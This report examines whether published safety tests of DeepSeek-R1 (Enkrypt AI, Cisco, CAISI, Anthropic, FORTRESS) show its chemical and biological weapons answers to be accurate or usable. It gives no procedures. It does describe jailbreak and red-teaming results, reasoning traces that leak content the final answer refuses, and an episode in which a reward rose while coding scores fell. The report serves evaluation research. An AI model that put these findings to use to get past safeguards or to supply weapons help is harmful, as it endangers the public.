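# How accurate and usable are DeepSeek-R1's answers on chemical and biological weapons? The evidence from expert grading

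## DeepSeek-R1 and what it means to grade an answer

DeepSeek-R1 is a large language model that DeepSeek, an AI company in Hangzhou, China, released on 20 January 2025 under the MIT License, which lets anyone use, alter and sell the software (DeepSeek, 2025). Safety testers soon reported that R1 often answers requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. These answers may be of little use to the person asking, since fluent instructions can be wrong, and many published tests of R1 count the answers without checking them.

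### The model and its versions

R1 has open weights, which means that anyone can download the 671 billion numbers that the model acquired in training and that determine its output. With enough hardware, they can run R1 privately or train it further. Marjanović, Patel and colleagues (2025) note in *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology*, a study of the model's reasoning, that DeepSeek published the weights and the training procedure but not the training data. Outsiders therefore cannot look up which chemistry or biology texts R1 learned from.

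Because R1's weights are open, a test result also depends on whether the tester used DeepSeek's official service or a downloaded copy. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), the company's own paper on the model, describes a filter that DeepSeek applies to R1 on the official service. A keyword list flags suspect conversations, a second model reviews them, and the system can then withdraw the reply. A downloaded copy has no such filter. On the company's set of 1,120 safety questions, 25.2% of R1's replies were unsafe without the filter and 8.5% with it.

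R1 is a reasoning model. Unlike an ordinary language model, which starts its answer immediately, it first writes a long passage, visible to the user, in which it tries an approach, checks it and sometimes abandons it. DeepSeek trained R1 to do this mostly through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a problem many times and training strengthens whatever earned a high reward. For mathematics and code, a program can calculate the reward by comparing the result with a known solution or running the code against tests.

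Open-ended requests have no answer key, so Guo and colleagues graded the answers with reward models, which are networks that predict how good an answer is. The helpfulness model was trained on 66,000 pairs of answers that another DeepSeek model had ranked. A long practical procedure would be graded this way too. Training favoured the version that a model judged more helpful, and nobody tried the procedure out. The company's researchers knew the weakness of such rewards. In one experiment the reward kept rising while the model's programming scores fell, and they confined this kind of training to the last 400 of 1,700 steps in the final stage. R1's results in mathematics are therefore weak evidence that its practical instructions are good, though none of this proves that they are bad.

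On 28 May 2025 DeepSeek released an update, R1-0528, which several of the evaluations tested instead of the January model. In the release note, DeepSeek (2025) listed better benchmark scores and fewer hallucinations, meaning false or misleading output. According to VentureBeat, the update also reasons at greater length, averaging 23,000 tokens (word fragments) per question on a mathematics competition where the January model used 12,000, and its accuracy rose from 70% to 87.5%. GDN Online reported that DeepSeek put the drop in hallucinations at about 45–50% for tasks such as rewriting and summarizing. The prompts for those tasks already contain the correct content, so the figure is weak evidence of how well the model recalls a procedure from memory.

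DeepSeek has since released stronger models, including V4-Pro in August 2026. Deccan Chronicle's *DeepSeek Pushes Out Updated AI Model It Says is Faster, Leaner* (2026) reports an update in October 2026. R1 remains relevant because the company cannot recall the copies people have already downloaded.

### Four questions about one answer

Suppose someone who has never baked asks a model how to make a plain white loaf. A tester can grade the reply on four measures. Compliance is whether the model answered instead of refusing, even if the answer is wrong. Accuracy is the share of the answer's factual claims and steps that are correct. Completeness is whether the answer includes every step and condition the task needs. Actionability is whether a given reader could carry out the answer as written, without adding knowledge of their own.

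A reply can pass any three of these and fail the fourth. For example, a model asked for a bread recipe might comply and give every step, with exact quantities, times and temperatures, in language a beginner can follow. But if one instruction is wrong and has the baker stir the yeast into boiling water, the yeast will die and the loaf won't rise.

Suppose the water is corrected but the rising time is left out, so the dough goes straight from kneading into the oven. Every remaining sentence is true, and a beginner can still follow the recipe, but the bread comes out dense and hard only because the recipe is incomplete.

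A third version reads: 65% hydration, 2% salt, 1% instant yeast, bulk until doubled, shape, proof, bake hot with steam. A professional baker has everything needed to make the bread, but the beginner can't start without knowing what the percentages refer to. Actionability therefore depends on both the answer and its reader, and a test result that doesn't specify the reader is incomplete.

An R1 answer could fail only on compliance because the model's reasoning is visible. R1 might work out a sound and readable recipe in its reasoning, then decline to give one in its final answer. A tester who reads only the final answer would record a refusal, even though the user can see the recipe. Results from Guo and colleagues suggest that this happens with real requests. On HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests, R1 without the filter had a safety score of 58% with its reasoning hidden and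 35% with the reasoning included.

Users' own mistakes can also make R1's answers less accurate. Marjanović and colleagues found that when a prompt contradicts what R1 has learned, the model often notes the conflict in its reasoning but follows the prompt anyway. A beginner who writes that yeast needs boiling water may get a recipe built around that mistake, which an experienced baker wouldn't have made.

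Some faults in an answer matter more than others. A critical error is a mistake or omission that by itself makes the whole procedure fail, as the boiling water does. An omission is a step or condition that the answer leaves out, and it can be critical (no yeast) or trivial (no advice to let the loaf cool before slicing). A vague step is true but leaves the reader to fill in the details. "Let the dough rise until it is ready" can be vague for a beginner but adequate for a baker who knows what ready dough looks like.

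A percentage for accuracy can mislead because a single critical error can ruin the result. A bread recipe of twenty statements could be 95% accurate and still yield no bread if the one wrong statement were about the water. Another recipe with five small mistakes, such as an oven ten degrees too hot and a tin slightly too large, would be only 75% accurate but would yield an acceptable loaf.

A longer procedure is more likely to contain a critical error. If each of twenty steps has a 95% chance of being free of critical errors, and the steps are independent, the chance that the whole procedure is free of them is 0.95 to the twentieth power, or about 36%. Real steps are not independent, and some errors can be noticed and fixed, as when a baker sees that the dough has not risen and starts again with fresh yeast. The calculation still shows roughly how quickly a small error rate per step adds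 up, especially when a failure does not show until the end.

### Four ways of marking an answer

A harm classifier provides the weakest evidence of correctness, because it labels text harmful or harmless without checking whether it is true. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a US non-profit, publishes a set of these models for HarmBench, together with the marking rules. Under the rules in CAIS's *HarmBench Classifiers*, vague or very short output does not count as harmful, and a warning attached to harmful output does not excuse it. A clear attempt counts even if, for example, the code it contains has errors, so an answer with wrong instructions can still be labelled harmful. CAIS reports that this classifier agreed with human labels 93% of the time, against 67% for an earlier one, Llama Guard. The human labellers judged whether the harmful behaviour had occurred, so high agreement does not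 show that the answers were correct.

DeepSeek's own safety tests are of the same kind. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, labelled each reply safe, unsafe or rejected, and Guo and colleagues say that its labels matched human ones in over 95% of a sample. They also write that R1's reasoning lets it provide dangerous plans "with better operational feasibility and executability", but these labels can't confirm or refute that claim because they don't measure accuracy or actionability. A bad safety score also may not concern weapons. Guo and colleagues attribute R1's poor HarmBench result to intellectual property questions, such as requests for song lyrics.

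Some automatic graders give more than a yes or no. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024) introduced one that scores how specific and convincing a response is. The motive was a suspicion that researchers who get past a model's refusals often overstate their success, since the paper found serious shortcomings in existing scoring methods. A grader like this can give an empty answer a low score, but it is much less able to catch a detailed false one. The boiling-water recipe, for example, is specific and would convince anyone who does not bake.

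A multiple-choice test checks whether answers are correct, because every question has an answer key. It is easy to run, and anyone with the questions can repeat it. But the model only picks from a list and never writes a procedure, so the test cannot show whether it would leave out a step, put steps in the wrong order or give an instruction that a beginner could not follow. Guessing also inflates the score. R1 got 71.5% on GPQA Diamond, a set of four-option questions in physics, chemistry and biology at doctoral level. If a model can answer a share k of the questions without guessing and picks at random on the rest, it scores k + (1 − k)/4 on average, so a score of 71.5% corresponds to a k of about 62%.

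R1 did far worse when it had to produce facts without options to choose from. Guo and colleagues report that it answered 30.1% of questions correctly on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. These questions cover obscure facts, so the format accounts for only part of the gap. Even so, a good multiple-choice score does not measure the share of true sentences in a free-form answer.

Rubric grading assesses the written answer itself. Experts list specific questions in advance, such as whether the water is lukewarm, whether the dough gets time to rise, and whether the recipe gives an oven temperature. An LLM judge, a language model that marks another model's answers, then goes through the list. This can catch both wrong and missing steps, but an answer loses no marks for an error the rubric's writers didn't foresee. A sound but unusual method, such as making sourdough without packaged yeast,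 may lose marks it deserves. Unless the rubric weights its items, a mistake about the yeast that ruins the loaf counts the same as a minor mistake about the tin.

The judge also makes errors. It may give credit for a phrase that resembles the expected answer but is wrong. Results also depend on the choice of judge. When Guo and colleagues ran HarmBench, a smaller model gave unreliable results, so they switched to GPT-4o. That task was labelling harm, which is easier than checking a technical claim.

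Grading by domain experts gives the strongest evidence of the four methods. An expert can notice a mistake that isn't on a checklist, see that two correct steps are in the wrong order, and judge whether a fault is critical or cosmetic. Expert grading is slow and expensive, so samples are usually small, and a careful study needs at least two graders per answer to measure how often they disagree. Experts also tend to overestimate how usable an answer is for novices, because they fill in missing details without noticing. A baker, for example, reads "bulk until doubled" as a complete instruction.

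No responsible evaluator will settle a dispute about a weapons procedure by carrying it out, as one could settle a dispute about a bread recipe by baking the loaf. Even the best grading of weapons answers therefore remains an informed judgement on a text.

### Why full expert gradings seldom appear

To check a grading, outsiders would need the request, the model's answer and the expert's reasons for each mark. But those reasons can also correct the answer. If an expert grading a bread recipe writes "fine, except that the water should be lukewarm", the note both justifies the mark and fixes the recipe. This is harmless for bread, but a published correction to a weapons answer would fix that answer for its readers too. Leaving the correction out helps less than one might expect, since even "the mistake is in the second step" shows readers where to look. A verdict of "all correct" is no safer,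 because readers would then know that an expert has vouched for this answer, when before it was one of many doubtful texts.

Evaluators also have a scientific reason to keep their questions secret, because questions that appear online can end up in the training data of later models, which then do well from memory. DeepSeek filtered R1's training data to remove passages that overlapped with test questions, but Guo and colleagues concede that this method cannot detect paraphrases.

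So evaluators tend to release an overall score and a description of the method, but not the answers. A reader who learns only that a model scored 80% on a private test cannot tell whether the model lost marks for the size of the tin or for the boiling water.

Evaluators could still safely publish details such as the number of answers, the graders' fields, how often the graders agreed and the share of answers with at least one critical error, since none of these reveals a procedure. They might hesitate over the error rate, because a low one would show people seeking such weapons that the model is useful. But the danger of publishing the answers does not by itself explain why even summary figures from experts grading R1's weapons answers are not public.

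## The first safety reports on DeepSeek-R1 and what they checked

Within three weeks of R1's release, two groups had published counts of how often it answers dangerous requests, and the head of a rival AI company had described a test of his own. An academic group reported its tests in April 2025, and a US government centre did so in September. All five found that R1 or its update refused less often than the American models they tested alongside it.

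### How often R1 answered

Enkrypt AI, a Boston company that sells security and compliance software for AI, tested R1 by red teaming, or deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses. In its *Red Teaming Report* (2025), 13% of the attacks in what it calls the CBRN test (normally short for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) got R1 to produce the content the testers wanted. The company says this is 3.5 times the rate for OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus and twice the rate for GPT-4o, which implies rates of about 4% and 6.5%. The queries covered chemistry, biology and cybersecurity, so the 13% combines results for questions about toxic substances and questions about hacking.

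The report does not give the number of queries or identify who or what graded the answers, and both affect how the 13% figure should be interpreted. If Enkrypt AI sent 100 queries, the 95% confidence interval would be about 8% to 21%. If it sent 30, the interval would be about 5% to 30%. The comparison with o1 is even less certain, because o1 would have produced only about four such answers in 100 queries, and two more or fewer would change the ratio substantially. Enkrypt AI nevertheless rated R1's CBRN risk "high", the same rating it gave for bias, where 83% of its attacks succeeded.

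On the day Enkrypt AI announced its findings, researchers from Cisco, a maker of networking equipment, and the University of Pennsylvania reported a much worse result for R1, which blocked none of their 50 prompts (Fortune, 2025). According to SecurityWeek, the prompts came from HarmBench, and o1 failed to block 26% of them. HarmBench has seven categories, ranging from chemical weapons to copyright violations. An even spread would put about seven of the 50 prompts in each, so probably only a handful were chemical or biological requests.

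Marjanović and colleagues' count is more useful because they named their grader and gave results by category. They sent R1 200 HarmBench requests in six categories and had Llama Guard, a harm classifier, label the replies. In the category "Chemical & Biological Weapons/Drugs", Llama Guard flagged 46.4% of R1's answers as harmful, compared with 3.6% for DeepSeek-V3, the company's ordinary language model from December 2024.

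The paper does not state how many requests the category held, but the percentages imply 28, the smallest number that can produce 46.4%, 3.6% and a third model's 7.1%. The same calculation for the other five categories gives 40, 19, 58, 34 and 21, and the six numbers add up to exactly 200. Llama Guard therefore flagged 13 of R1's 28 answers and one of V3's. A gap that wide is unlikely to be due to chance. R1's rate is much less certain, since 13 out of 28 is compatible with anything from about 30% to 64%. Not all 28 requests concern weapons. The category includes illegal drugs, and the paper's example of a hazardous substance is a pesticide.

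The US government later ran a much broader test. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), compared R1, R1-0528 and the newer DeepSeek-V3.1 with four American models on 19 benchmarks. In NIST's summary, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the result closest to this report's question is the response rate to overtly malicious requests. When testers used a common technique for defeating refusals, R1-0528 responded to 94% of these requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models.

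The summary mentions no grading of chemical or biological answers. It also does not list the subjects of the malicious requests, but TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* names phishing and malware among them. The same article reports that CAISI ran the models from their weights, not through the companies' services, so DeepSeek's filter on its official service did not affect the result. The 94% is therefore good evidence that someone with a downloaded copy of R1-0528 can get it to respond to malicious requests, but it does not show how a chemist would rate the responses.

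These four results, 13%, 46%, 94% and 100%, are rates of different things, so they don't contradict each other. Marjanović and colleagues sent plain requests, while Cisco and CAISI tried to get past the refusals. CAISI's figure is also for the May update, which NIST describes as DeepSeek's most secure model. Enkrypt AI's figure comes from queries that nobody outside the company can inspect. None of the four can be used as the rate at which R1 gives real help with a weapon.

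### Why a flagged answer may still be useless

DeepSeek built R1 and V3 on the same base model, V3-base, which it had trained on 14.8 trillion tokens of text. Both therefore started with the same knowledge of chemistry and biology, yet Llama Guard flagged R1's answers thirteen times as often as V3's. Most of that difference must come from how readily each model answers. R1's extra training may also have made it better at organizing its knowledge, but a count of flagged answers cannot show that.

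The small models in the same test support this reading. Google's Gemma-2-9B, which has roughly one seventy-fifth as many parameters as V3, also scored 3.6%. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B scored 7.1%, about twice as high as V3, because it refused less often and not because it knows twice as much chemistry.

R1 did worst on requests for misinformation, where Llama Guard flagged 58.8% of its answers. A harmful answer in that category is normally false. In the chemical and biological category, a false answer would usually be less dangerous because it would not work. The classifier uses the same label in both categories.

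How much a classifier's flag should change a reader's mind depends on how much more often it flags good text than bad. Suppose a classifier labels text "bread recipe", and half of a model's recipes would produce a decent loaf. The odds that any given recipe works are one to one. After the classifier flags a recipe, those odds are multiplied by the share of good recipes it flags divided by the share of bad ones it flags. If it flags 95% of both, the ratio is 1 and the chance that a flagged recipe works stays at 50%. If it flags 95% of the good ones and 90% of the bad ones, perhaps because a few bad recipes are too garbled to recognise, the chance rises to about 51%.

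R1's 13 flagged answers could therefore include anywhere from zero to 13 sound procedures. Thirteen is a rough upper limit, since a refusal gives the user no procedure to follow. That limit could be too low, because Llama Guard may have labeled some harmful answers safe. If its 67% agreement with human labels in the CAIS comparison held for these 28 answers, people would disagree with about nine of its labels.

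Compliance is a less useful first measure for R1 than for a model that runs only on its maker's servers. A model that refuses cannot help anyone, but users who host an open-weight model themselves can get around its safeguards, however robust, as NIST (2026) points out in its summary of a later assessment of the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2. A determined user of R1 can therefore eventually get past a refusal, and the potential harm then depends on how much the model knows and how well it can explain it.

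CAISI found that the best DeepSeek model it tested lagged behind the best American model on almost every benchmark, with the widest gap in software engineering and cyber tasks. This tempers the 94% figure, because a model can be more willing than its rivals to answer but less able to answer well. But benchmark scores in other fields do not show how far R1 falls short on a chemical or biological procedure. NIST reports that CAISI, in its evaluation of the newer DeepSeek V4, reproduced the company's own result on GPQA Diamond, which tests scientific knowledge but only through multiple-choice questions.

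### Enkrypt AI's mustard gas example

Enkrypt AI printed one of the answers it counted as a success. The question was how sulfur mustard (mustard gas) acts on DNA, and R1 explained the biochemistry. In its press release, Enkrypt AI (2025) called this "a clear biosecurity threat" and warned that such output could help people develop chemical or biological weapons.

The example does not support so strong a claim. The question belongs to toxicology, the study of how poisons harm the body, and knowing what a substance does inside a cell is different from knowing how to obtain or make it. The information is not new either. Computer Weekly's *DeepSeek-R1 more readily generates dangerous content than other large language models* noted that scientists have studied these interactions for years, but then repeated that the answer was a potential biosecurity threat. On the measures in the previous section,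 R1 complied, and its answer may have been entirely accurate, but actionability hardly applies because the answer contains no procedure to carry out.

Enkrypt AI defines its test as a check on whether testers can get a model to generate "graduate level" content in chemistry, biology and cybersecurity, so a good textbook explanation counts as a successful attack. If the example answer is typical, the 13% mostly measures how often R1 will discuss advanced science on a sensitive subject, which it would also do for a medical student.

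Because the example Enkrypt AI published is mild, the public case that R1 helps with such weapons depends on answers that no outsider has seen, graded by a method that the company has not described. Enkrypt AI may have chosen a mild example on purpose, since printing a dangerous one would have been irresponsible, and the other successful answers may have been more dangerous.

Enkrypt AI's *DeepSeek Safety Report* (2025) prints the answer without comment from a chemist or toxicologist, and there is no sign that anyone checked it. A table on the company's web page for the report covers the risks in a NIST framework. It rates R1 "Highly Vulnerable" for CBRN information, but marks "Confabulation", the framework's word for hallucination, as "Not Tested". In the general account of its methods, the company promises techniques that detect hallucinated content, so it seems that Enkrypt AI offers such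 a check but did not apply it here.

The company's claim about computer code has a similar problem, even though code is far easier to test for correctness. According to the press release, R1 was 4.5 times more likely than o1 to generate "functional hacking tools". The underlying report counts "insecure code" and doesn't describe anyone running the code to see whether it worked. This is a good reason to be careful with the same company's claims about chemistry.

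Enkrypt AI has a commercial interest in alarming results. Its report ends with a checklist that recommends automated red teaming, guardrails and continuous monitoring, and the press release describes the company as a platform that detects, removes and monitors threats in AI systems. Its counts could still be right, since security firms often find real faults in other people's products, and Cisco and CAISI also found it easy to get answers from R1. But given that commercial interest, a sceptical reader needs the missing details, especially the number of queries and the rules for marking them.

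### Anthropic's test of hard-to-find information

The claim that comes closest to assessing the value of R1's answers was made in an interview published on 5 February 2025. Schneider (2025) interviewed Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, for *ChinaTalk*, a podcast and newsletter about China. Near the end, Amodei said that Anthropic runs national security evaluations to test whether a model can generate information about bioweapons that people cannot find on Google or cannot easily find in textbooks.

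In the ChinaTalk transcript, Amodei said the DeepSeek model "did the worst of basically any model we'd ever tested", explaining that it had "absolutely no blocks whatsoever against generating this information". "Worst" therefore refers to the missing refusals. He did not say that the model's answers were more correct or complete than those of other models. He added, "I don't think today's models are literally dangerous in this way", but said that models might become so later that year or the next.

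Amodei gave no figures and did not say how many questions Anthropic had asked, who had graded the answers or how other models had scored. He also did not name the DeepSeek model. He probably meant R1, because the interview took place two weeks after R1's release and covered that release at length, but V3 was also available by then.

His words can be read as a stronger or a weaker claim. The stronger claim is that the DeepSeek model produced true and useful information that a person would struggle to find elsewhere. The weaker one is that the model never refused when Anthropic asked for such information, whatever the quality of its replies. His comment about blocks fits the weaker claim better. His remark about danger fits both, since a few rare facts, even true ones, do not amount to a working procedure.

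The difference matters because invented facts are also missing from Google and textbooks. To show that a model has supplied rare knowledge, a tester has to establish that the statement is both hard to find and true, and for bioweapons, checking that it is true takes an expert. Anthropic may have had experts do this, but Amodei did not say so.

He too had an interest in the matter, since Anthropic competes with DeepSeek and he argued in the same interview for tighter controls on sales of advanced chips to China. But his statement that present models were not dangerous in this way did not strengthen that case, and people tend to be more believable when they volunteer a point against their own side. The forecast he then made was about AI models in general and does not apply to R1 itself, because the copies people downloaded in January 2025 have not changed since.

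### Whether experts have graded R1's answers directly

None of these five tests includes a published expert grading. A search of arXiv, the server where AI researchers post most of their papers, also found no study since R1's release in which people trained in chemistry or biology had marked a sample of R1's weapons-related answers and reported how many were wrong.

This search was narrow, so its result is provisional. It did not cover medical journals, biosecurity groups, defence research institutes or the scientific advisers of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the treaty banning such weapons. A defence institute would be a natural place for such work and might well keep it secret. The best-known safety reports on R1 contain no error rate for its chemical or biological answers, and the search found no AI paper that supplies one.

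For *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (2026), chemistry experts compared pairs of answers from other models, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B, and judged which would be more likely to help a novice succeed. These comparisons don't give an error rate, and both answers in a pair could fail. The study does show that researchers can recruit qualified people to read such material and publish their method without printing the answers. For R1, the nearest substitute for expert grading is FORTRESS, a test in which language models graded the answers using rubrics written by people.

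## FORTRESS, where people wrote the rubrics and models did the marking

FORTRESS is a safety benchmark published in June 2025 by Scale AI, a US company that supplies training data and evaluations to AI developers. People wrote a separate rubric for each prompt, so a score carries more information than the single label that Llama Guard gave each of R1's answers. R1 had the highest risk score of the 26 models in the paper, which means its answers contained many of the details a person asking about a weapon would want. The score doesn't show whether those details were correct, judging by the sample questions in the paper, which cover only whether a detail is present.

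### How FORTRESS produces a score

*FORTRESS* (Knight, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) reports results for 500 public prompts. A small group of red teamers wrote them in March and April 2025, and another person reviewed each one. Scale AI keeps roughly 500 more private so that developers cannot train their models on them.

Of the 500 public prompts, 180 concern chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive (CBRNE) topics. The chemical group has 37 prompts and the biological group 30. Nearly all the others cover explosives (65) or radiological and nuclear topics (47), so the CBRNE score reflects those subjects more than chemical and biological weapons.

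For each prompt, the red teamer also wrote four to seven yes-or-no questions about the answer, with "yes" counting towards harm. The model under test then answers the prompt once. Three LLM judges (OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro) each go through the questions, and the majority decides every one. The average risk score is the mean share of "yes" verdicts:

average risk score = (100 / N) × Σ (yesᵢ / nᵢ)

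Here N is the number of prompts, nᵢ is the number of questions for prompt i, and yesᵢ is the number of those questions on which at least two judges voted yes. An answer with four "yes" verdicts out of five scores 80. All questions in a rubric have equal weight.

A model could get an average risk score of 77 by giving 77% of the details in every answer, or by giving every detail for 77% of the prompts and refusing the rest. The second model would probably be more dangerous, since a procedure with a quarter of its details missing may be useless. The average risk score is therefore not the share of prompts that led to a harmful answer.

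Each prompt also has a harmless counterpart on a similar subject, such as a request for the history of a famous robbery. A model's over-refusal score is the share of these harmless prompts that it refuses. Without this second measure, a model could get a perfect safety result by refusing everything.

### R1's results

Knight and colleagues' results for R1 and five other models were as follows.

| Model | Risk score, 180 CBRNE prompts | Risk score, all 500 prompts | Harmless prompts refused |
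|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 77.24 | 78.05 | 0.60% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (latest version tested) | 65.44 | 66.29 | 1.40% |
| GPT-4o | 51.75 | 50.30 | 1.60% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 49.38 | 46.98 | 1.20% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 23.33 | 22.65 | 5.00% |
| o3 | 13.97 | 17.20 | 7.80% |

R1's lead is unlikely to be an accident of the public prompts. Scale AI's *Fortress* leaderboard also includes the private prompts, and R1's risk score there is 74.39 ± 2.72. As of September 2026, that was still the highest score listed, about 11 points above the next. The red teamers also did not use R1 when they developed the prompts, so they could not have tailored them to its weaknesses.

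The paper's abstract gives R1's over-refusal score as 0.06, while the table gives 0.60. The table must be right, because a single refusal among the 500 harmless prompts is 0.2%, which makes 0.06% impossible. The breakdown by subject fits three refusals, or 0.6%: none of the 180 CBRNE prompts, one of the 132 on political violence and terrorism, and two of the 188 on crime. Knight and colleagues repeat the wrong figure on Scale AI's web page for the paper. The error doesn't affect the argument, since R1 refused almost nothing harmless on either figure.

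Some details of the test could have affected R1's risk score. Knight and colleagues call the model only "DeepSeek R1". They probably mean the January version, because they say their models date from May 2024 to April 2025, although their list also includes Claude Opus 4, from May 2025. They limited R1 to 8,192 tokens per reply, a quarter of o3's limit. If R1's reasoning counted towards that limit, some answers may have been cut off and scored lower than they should have. They also do not say whether the judges read R1's reasoning or only its final answer. That choice changed R1's safety score by 23 points in DeepSeek's own HarmBench test.

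As in the Llama Guard test, differences between models on FORTRESS have more to do with refusals than with knowledge. Llama 3.1 405B has almost six times as many parameters as Llama 3.1 70B, yet its risk score on the CBRNE prompts was less than half as high. Knight and colleagues mention a virology test that put o3 at the 94th percentile of expert virologists and GPT-4o at the 53rd, but o3's risk score on the CBRNE prompts was only 14, compared with 52 for GPT-4o.

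The 54-point gap between R1 and Llama 3.1 405B is good evidence that R1 gives far more detail when someone pushes it. The gap can't show that R1 has more knowledge of chemistry or biology, because we don't know what Llama would have written if it hadn't refused.

R1 seldom refuses, so its score probably depends more on what it writes. Yet it scored almost the same in all three domains, with 77.24 for CBRNE, 77.98 for political violence and terrorism, and 78.86 for crime. If the rubrics tested technical correctness, we might expect R1 to do worse on advanced chemistry than on fraud. The similar scores are consistent with rubrics that measure how much detail R1 gives on any subject. This is only weak evidence, though, because the red teamers wrote a separate rubric for each prompt and may have set easier questions in the technical fields.

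### The chemical and biological prompts

FORTRESS does not give separate chemical and biological scores for R1 in its tables. A chart breaks the results down by topic, but the text reports only that R1 exceeded 80 in several of the ten topics. Biology was a weak point for most models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored 70.16 there, about five points above its CBRNE average.

The CBRNE average leaves plenty of room for R1's results on the two topics. If R1 averaged 80 on explosives and on radiological and nuclear topics, its average on the 67 chemical and biological prompts would have to be about 73. If it averaged 70 on the former, the figure for the latter would be about 89. (Both sums treat the four topics as separate groups that make up the whole domain, which is nearly but not exactly true.)

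Separate scores would also be imprecise. If answers typically differ from the average by 30 to 40 points, the 95% margin is 11 to 14 points either way for 30 prompts and 10 to 13 for 37. Inspect Evals' *FORTRESS*, a version of the test in an open collection hosted by the UK government's AI Security Institute, reran part of the benchmark on GPT-4.1 mini. The model scored 58.5 on all the prompts about political violence and terrorism, compared with 59.40 in the paper, and 57.1 on a group of 31 of them, compared with 63.39. A six-point difference on a group that small therefore means little, even for the same model.

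Inspect Evals notes that some prompts have a topic from one domain but are labelled with another, such as "Terrorism" under CBRNE. This adds some further uncertainty, because selecting prompts by topic gives a slightly different set from selecting them by domain.

Sampling error of this size cannot explain a gap of 54 points, so the main finding stands. But 37 chemical and 30 biological prompts cannot cover the range of tasks a weapon would involve, from finding information to practical work. A model could do well on these prompts and be useless for other tasks, or the reverse.

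### Marks for a detail, right or wrong

Suppose a rubric for a white loaf has five questions: does the answer list the ingredients, give a quantity for each, name the equipment, give an oven temperature and a baking time, and explain how to tell when the loaf is done?

One answer gives everything except the last item, and calls for 10 grams of salt to 500 grams of flour. It scores four out of five and makes good bread. Another answer is identical except that it calls for 100 grams of salt. It also scores four out of five, because it gives a quantity for each ingredient, but the dough will barely rise and the bread will be too salty to eat.

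A rubric of this kind can even rank a worse answer above a better one. A recipe with correct quantities that leaves out the equipment and the test for doneness would probably work, because most people own a bowl and a tin and can see when bread is brown. But it scores only three out of five, lower than the recipe with 100 grams of salt.

The six sample questions in Knight and colleagues' paper are of this type. Four come from one chemical rubric, shown in the diagram of the method, and ask whether the response provides instructions, specific quantities, a list of equipment and the conditions for the procedure. The other two, in the text, are about explosives and also ask whether the response "provides" something. None of the six asks whether a quantity is correct, whether the steps are in the right order or whether the result would work.

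Some of the rubric's wording leaves a little room to grade correctness. One question is whether the response gives conditions that are "specific" and "necessary", and a strict judge could answer no if the procedure needs different ones. But the rubric doesn't supply the right conditions, and a judge without that information will most likely look for a plausible figure and answer yes.

Six questions are a small sample of the more than 2,000 in the public set, and others may be stricter. Scale AI has released all 500 public rubrics, so a chemist could count how many questions test correctness. The count is unlikely to be high, because Knight and colleagues' rules for writing rubrics call for questions that are "easy to verify", and it is often harder to verify that a temperature is right than that an answer includes one.

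Some marks may not concern the procedure. *ROK-FORTRESS* (Lee, Maurya and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by Scale AI and the Korea AI Safety Institute, reuses 739 of the original prompts but adapts the old rubrics to focus on harmful content instead of "harms of omission", such as missing disclaimers or safety warnings. Some of the original questions must therefore have raised a model's risk score when it left out a warning, even though the omission doesn't make an answer more useful. We don't know how much of R1's 77 comes from such questions.

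The follow-up also stops weighting all questions equally. A "yes" earns from one point for general facts to three for the most directly dangerous instructions. This is an improvement, but a judge still answers yes when the harmful content is present, whether or not it is correct. In the bread example, tripling the marks for quantities would still leave the good recipe and the salty one tied. Lee and colleagues did not test R1, but they did test DeepSeek-V3.2, which was among the higher-scoring models.

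Marking for presence also affects Knight and colleagues' estimate of what an attacker could get by using every model. They averaged the highest score any model achieved on each prompt and got 89.0, against 78.05 for R1 alone. They treat this as the worst case, in which the attacker picks the most vulnerable model every time. But the highest-scoring answer may be one in which the model filled gaps with invented figures. An attacker who chose answers by this score would get the most detailed ones, some of which could be worse than a shorter answer from another model.

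A very low score is therefore fair evidence that a model did not help, because an answer without quantities or conditions is usually useless to a novice. A high score suggests that an answer is not too vague to follow, though it could still be useless for other reasons. R1's score of 77 is evidence against the possibility, which the Llama Guard count could not rule out, that it agrees to requests and then writes only generalities, so its answers are at least specific enough to be worth checking.

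### What agreement with human markers measures

Knight and colleagues tested the judges by comparing their verdicts with those of people who had marked answers to the same prompts. The panel's majority verdict matched the human one 88.35% of the time on the CBRNE prompts and 89.05% overall. If a rubric has five questions and the errors are independent, the chance that all five verdicts on a single CBRNE answer match the human ones is 0.8835 to the fifth power, or about 54%. Many of these errors cancel out over 180 prompts.

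The judges' errors cancel out fully only if they are equally likely in either direction. The paper also reports that people agreed with 92.03% of the panel's "yes" verdicts, and that the panel voted yes on 93.94% of the questions where people had answered yes. If these figures and the 89.05% overall agreement describe the same marks, people answered yes to about 77% of the questions, and the panel voted yes on about 27% of those where people had answered no. A judge that always voted yes would then have agreed with people about 77% of the time.

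That last rate cannot hold for every model, because Llama 3.1 405B's entire score is below 27. Plain refusals are easy to mark, so the excess "yes" verdicts must come mostly from answers that engage with the request but fall short of what the question demands. When R1 falls short, its answers are almost always of this kind. Its score may therefore be somewhat too high even as a measure of which details are present.

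Selection also raised the agreement figures. Before the final run, the researchers rewrote ambiguous questions and dropped the 60 rubrics on which the model judges and the people agreed least. This is a sensible way to get consistent marking, but it may have removed some of the questions that came closest to testing correctness, because a language model and a non-specialist are especially likely to differ on questions that require expertise.

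Later work suggests that CBRNE answers are harder to mark than the original figures imply. In the Korean follow-up, Lee and colleagues had two people mark 1,489 rubric questions. The two markers agreed 94.0% of the time, giving a Cohen's kappa of 0.874 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The best of 2,024 panels of three models reached a kappa of only 0.736 against the human marks. The models marked CBRNE less accurately than any of the other three subjects in that test.

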